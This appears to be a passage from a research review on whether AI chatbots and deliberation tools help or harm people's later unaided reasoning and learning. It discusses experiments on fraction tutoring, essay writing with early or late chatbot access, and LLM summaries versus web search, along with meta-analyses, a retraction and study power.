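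Integrative complexity measures how far a writer or speaker recognises several viewpoints and connects them. Trained coders score each passage from 1 to 7. Three remarks about bus lanes would score roughly as follows.

| Remark | Score |
|---|---|
| Bus lanes are a waste of road. | 1 |
| Bus lanes slow drivers down, but they make buses more reliable. | 3 |
| How much they slow drivers down depends on how many of them switch to the bus, so a lane makes most sense where buses are already frequent. | 5 |

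Texts that fit such connections into a wider framework score 6 or 7. Trained coders normally agree well, with correlations of 0.8 or more, but the training takes time and one paragraph is a small sample of a person's thinking. Like the Discourse Quality Index, the score does not measure whether claims are true. People can also learn the style, so after a few sessions with a chatbot that summarises both sides, a participant might write "on the one hand" more often without having considered either side.

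### Two puzzles before and after a chat about guns

At least one trial of a deliberation tool planned to use the CRT. Braley's registration for the experiment with the Socratic chatbot, the written paragraph and the three other conditions lists two CRT questions, asked before and after, as a secondary outcome. The experiment took place on deliberation.io, an open-source platform. In 2025, Washington, D.C. became the first American city to adopt the platform, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The researchers also offered some participants money for thoughtful arguments. One group could earn a $1 bonus for an argument in the top quarter, and another could earn a one-in-ten chance of $10.

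The CRT result does not seem to have been published. The registry entry, last updated in August 2025, lists no paper. The abstract of *Beyond argumentation*, apparently from the same project, covers opinions, donations and the quality of arguments but doesn't mention the test. According to the entry, the experiment ran from 6 to 28 February 2025 and was registered on 26 February, so the researchers may have filed this plan after collecting most of the data.

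We can infer little from the lack of a reported effect, because two puzzles could detect only a large one. The registration gives the smallest effect the trial could detect for its main outcomes but not for this one, though we can estimate it roughly. If three CRT questions have a reliability of 0.65, the standard formula for shortening a test gives 0.55 for two. If half of the participants also get each question right, the score, from 0 to 2, has a standard deviation of about 0.83. The change in score between the two tests would then have a standard deviation of about 0.79, even if nobody's reasoning had changed.

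With 300 people in each condition, the smallest difference that the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is

2.8 × 0.79 × √(2/300) ≈ 0.18 questions.

So for every 100 people who talked to the Socratic chatbot, about 18 more than in the comparison group would have to get an extra puzzle right. About a third would already have had full marks, so the improvement would have to come from the other 65 or so. Hardly anyone would expect a conversation of about two minutes on guns and mental illness to improve people's ability to solve a puzzle about a bat and a ball that much.

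The registration also included plans for a second wave of 4,000 people to study medium-term effects and other topics. With 2,000 in each condition, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 7 people in 100, which is still a lot to expect from so short a conversation. An argument evaluation test on a different policy would have been a fairer test of transfer, because the chatbot had people practise judging arguments.

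### When researchers take the AI away

Better evidence on unaided performance comes from schoolwork and similar tasks. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent, while those who had worked without it throughout solved 74 per cent.

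Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this check without knowing any maths. The analysis kept 97 per cent of the AI group but only 74 per cent of the control group. The better estimate comes from a second experiment, which used a test taken beforehand to decide whom to exclude and found a smaller gap of 6 points (71 against 77 per cent, d = −0.20).

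How people used the AI seems to have mattered a good deal. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who said they hadn't used it did best, at 89 per cent, which suggests that abler people relied on it less. The groups had scored similarly on the earlier test, though that test had only three easy problems and may well have missed a difference in ability.

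The final problems followed immediately and were of the same kind as the earlier ones, so the experiment tested neither retention nor transfer. Some participants may have been annoyed at losing their help, particularly as they earned nothing for correct answers. A test the next morning would show whether the effect persists after any annoyance has faded.

An experiment in secondary schools is harder to explain away like that. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some of roughly 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. These students scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without access, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. Another version of the tool, designed to support students' own work, partly reduced the harm. The paper's own study of millions of interactions on a commercial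 maths platform also links generative AI to less study time and less learning, though it did not use random assignment.

### Early help and late help

The experiment by Zhi and colleagues is closer to deliberation because its 393 participants had to weigh conflicting evidence on a public issue. Playing city council members, they considered a company's offer to deal with its contamination of the water supply if the city dropped its lawsuits. They read seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

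Essays gained a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and comment on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost a point for each invented fact, repetition or writing error. A language model marked them, and on 100 essays it agreed with one of the researchers 95 per cent of the time about whether a given argument was present. After writing their essays, participants wrote down, without the chatbot, the main idea of as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

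| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People in a hurry did better when they had the chatbot from the start than when they got it at the end, and the opposite was true for people with half an hour. The paper's claim that early access impaired people's essays in the half-hour case is probably right, but it needs some care because no two conditions differ significantly on those essays. The reversal is highly significant (p < 0.001), and a pooled comparison of the two conditions that had the chatbot from the start with the other two gives a p-value of about 0.005, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

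The people who had the chatbot for only the first ten of thirty minutes are the most informative here, because they then worked alone for twenty. They had as much time alone as people in the last-third condition but got less out of it. They produced 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't already given them than people who had early access but only ten minutes in total. For people who never had the chatbot, the extra time added 2.10 such arguments. Perhaps the people who started with the chatbot felt that the job was mostly done.

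Recall was the only score in the table that came from a test everyone took unaided. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered about one fewer document than people who never had it, but they were no worse at telling true from false statements about the documents' facts. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between conditions.

Late access also had a benefit, since people given 30 minutes wrote less one-sided essays if they got the chatbot at the end than if they never got it. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.42 on average with late access and 4.41 without the chatbot, although both groups made about the same number of arguments in total. Eight people in the late-access group had argued only against the offer before the chatbot appeared, and then added about two arguments in favour, all of which the chatbot had mentioned.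 One said they had made their decision and written the essay first, then asked for pros and cons to strengthen it. The city council would have received a better essay, but this person may be no more likely to look for opposing arguments next time.

### Advice from summaries and from searches

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared learning from a language model with learning from web links in seven experiments with 10,462 people. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In the second, 1,979 people got the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary.

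People who learned from summaries spent less time learning, said they had learned less, and wrote shorter and more similar advice. In another experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found the advice from language model users less helpful and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

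The evidence for "shallower knowledge" in these experiments is largely what participants reported about themselves, and self-reports misled people in the Harvard physics classes. The independent raters did agree with the participants here. But raters can judge whether advice sounds helpful more easily than whether it is correct about, say, growing carrots in clay, so a factual test would have been useful. Participants' pay also didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so some of the difference could reflect a difference in effort that would have disappeared if they had been advising a worried friend with a real garden.

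### The favourable results

On 22 April 2026, a journal editor retracted Wang and Fan's 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education because of discrepancies in the analysis. Until then, it was the obvious source to cite for the opposite view. Its abstract, quoted in Human Progress' *ChatGPT's Great Effect on Students' Learning Performance*, reported a large benefit for learning (g = 0.867) and a moderate one for higher-order thinking (g = 0.457). (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.) According to the retraction notice, reproduced in De Martin's *Retraction Note* (2026), Wang and Fan hadn't responded to correspondence about the retraction. The meta-analysis's figures should no longer count as evidence, including the one for higher-order thinking, which would have been the most relevant here.

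Other favourable evidence remains. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis on mathematics that is updated as new studies appear, estimates a benefit of 0.50 after adjusting for publication bias, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72. For students in the health professions, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* finds a benefit of 0.53 from personalised learning aids across 12 randomised trials, but rates the certainty as very low. Its prediction range for a new study runs from −0.81 to 1.88, so the next trial could plausibly find serious harm or a very large benefit. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) finds a much smaller benefit, between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on which single study is left out.

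These averages don't contradict the experiments with fractions, because "AI" in a meta-analysis can mean a tutor that withholds the solution or a chatbot that gives it, which may well have opposite effects. The outcomes also mostly measure subject knowledge. A nursing student who learns more pharmacology with an AI tutor has benefited, but nobody has checked whether such students also get better at judging an argument about hospital closures.

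### Tools that ask instead of answering

The harm in these studies seems to come mostly from being given the answer. A chatbot that only asks questions gives the user no answer to copy, so the fraction experiments are a poor guide to its effects. The results for people who asked for hints, students with the supportive tutor and people who used Eleftheriou's step-by-step tutor all suggest that AI does less harm, and may do some good, when the user still has to do the work.

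Research on questions asked without AI is also mildly encouraging. Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, cite evidence that reading a chapter once, with pauses to ask oneself "Why might that be?", can improve comprehension more than reading it twice. *Systematic metacognitive reflection helps people discover farsighted decision strategies* describes an experiment in which people did better on their second attempt at a simulated management task if they had reflected on what they had done right and wrong. But the experiment used the same task both times, and the readers in the first example asked themselves the question.

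That difference could matter because somebody who relies on a chatbot for questions may be offloading the work of thinking of them. If a facilitator always asks for objections before a vote, the group has little reason to develop the habit and may not raise any at its next meeting without the facilitator. No experiment described here tests this. Gradually removing the prompts over several meetings seems a sensible precaution.

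The findings apply more directly to tools that supply content, such as a chatbot that briefs an assembly or a facilitator that summarises the options. With these tools, the results on timing suggest letting people read the briefing pack and write down a view before using the AI. The Habermas Machine's users already write first. But in a ten-minute online chat, nobody has time to work independently first, so early help may be better than none.

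### Follow-ups that measured something else

No published study seems to have tested whether users of a deliberation tool reason better on a new topic, or even on the old one after a delay. Li and colleagues came closest, but their groups discussed the same policy only minutes after using the chatbot. The Socratic dialogue project measured opinions in a follow-up after a month, and *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* looks at how people later voted. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Argyle, Bail and colleagues, recontacted participants after nearly three months, but none of its outcomes tested reasoning.

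The size of such a study may be one reason. Suppose researchers invited Li's groups back a week later to discuss a different policy without any preparation, and half of the chatbot's advantage over the video remained (d = 0.155 instead of 0.31). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, they would need about 650 groups of three in each condition, or some 3,900 people, and all three members of each group would have to return at the same time. The comparison would also be biased if less motivated people were more likely to drop out after one kind of preparation than the other.

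It would be easier to have participants come back one at a time. A week after the discussion, researchers could give each person a few short documents on an unfamiliar local dispute and half an hour to write a recommendation without AI. They could then score the recommendations using the same count of valid arguments as Zhi and colleagues. Supervision, in person or by video, would be worth the expense because unsupervised participants could use a chatbot.
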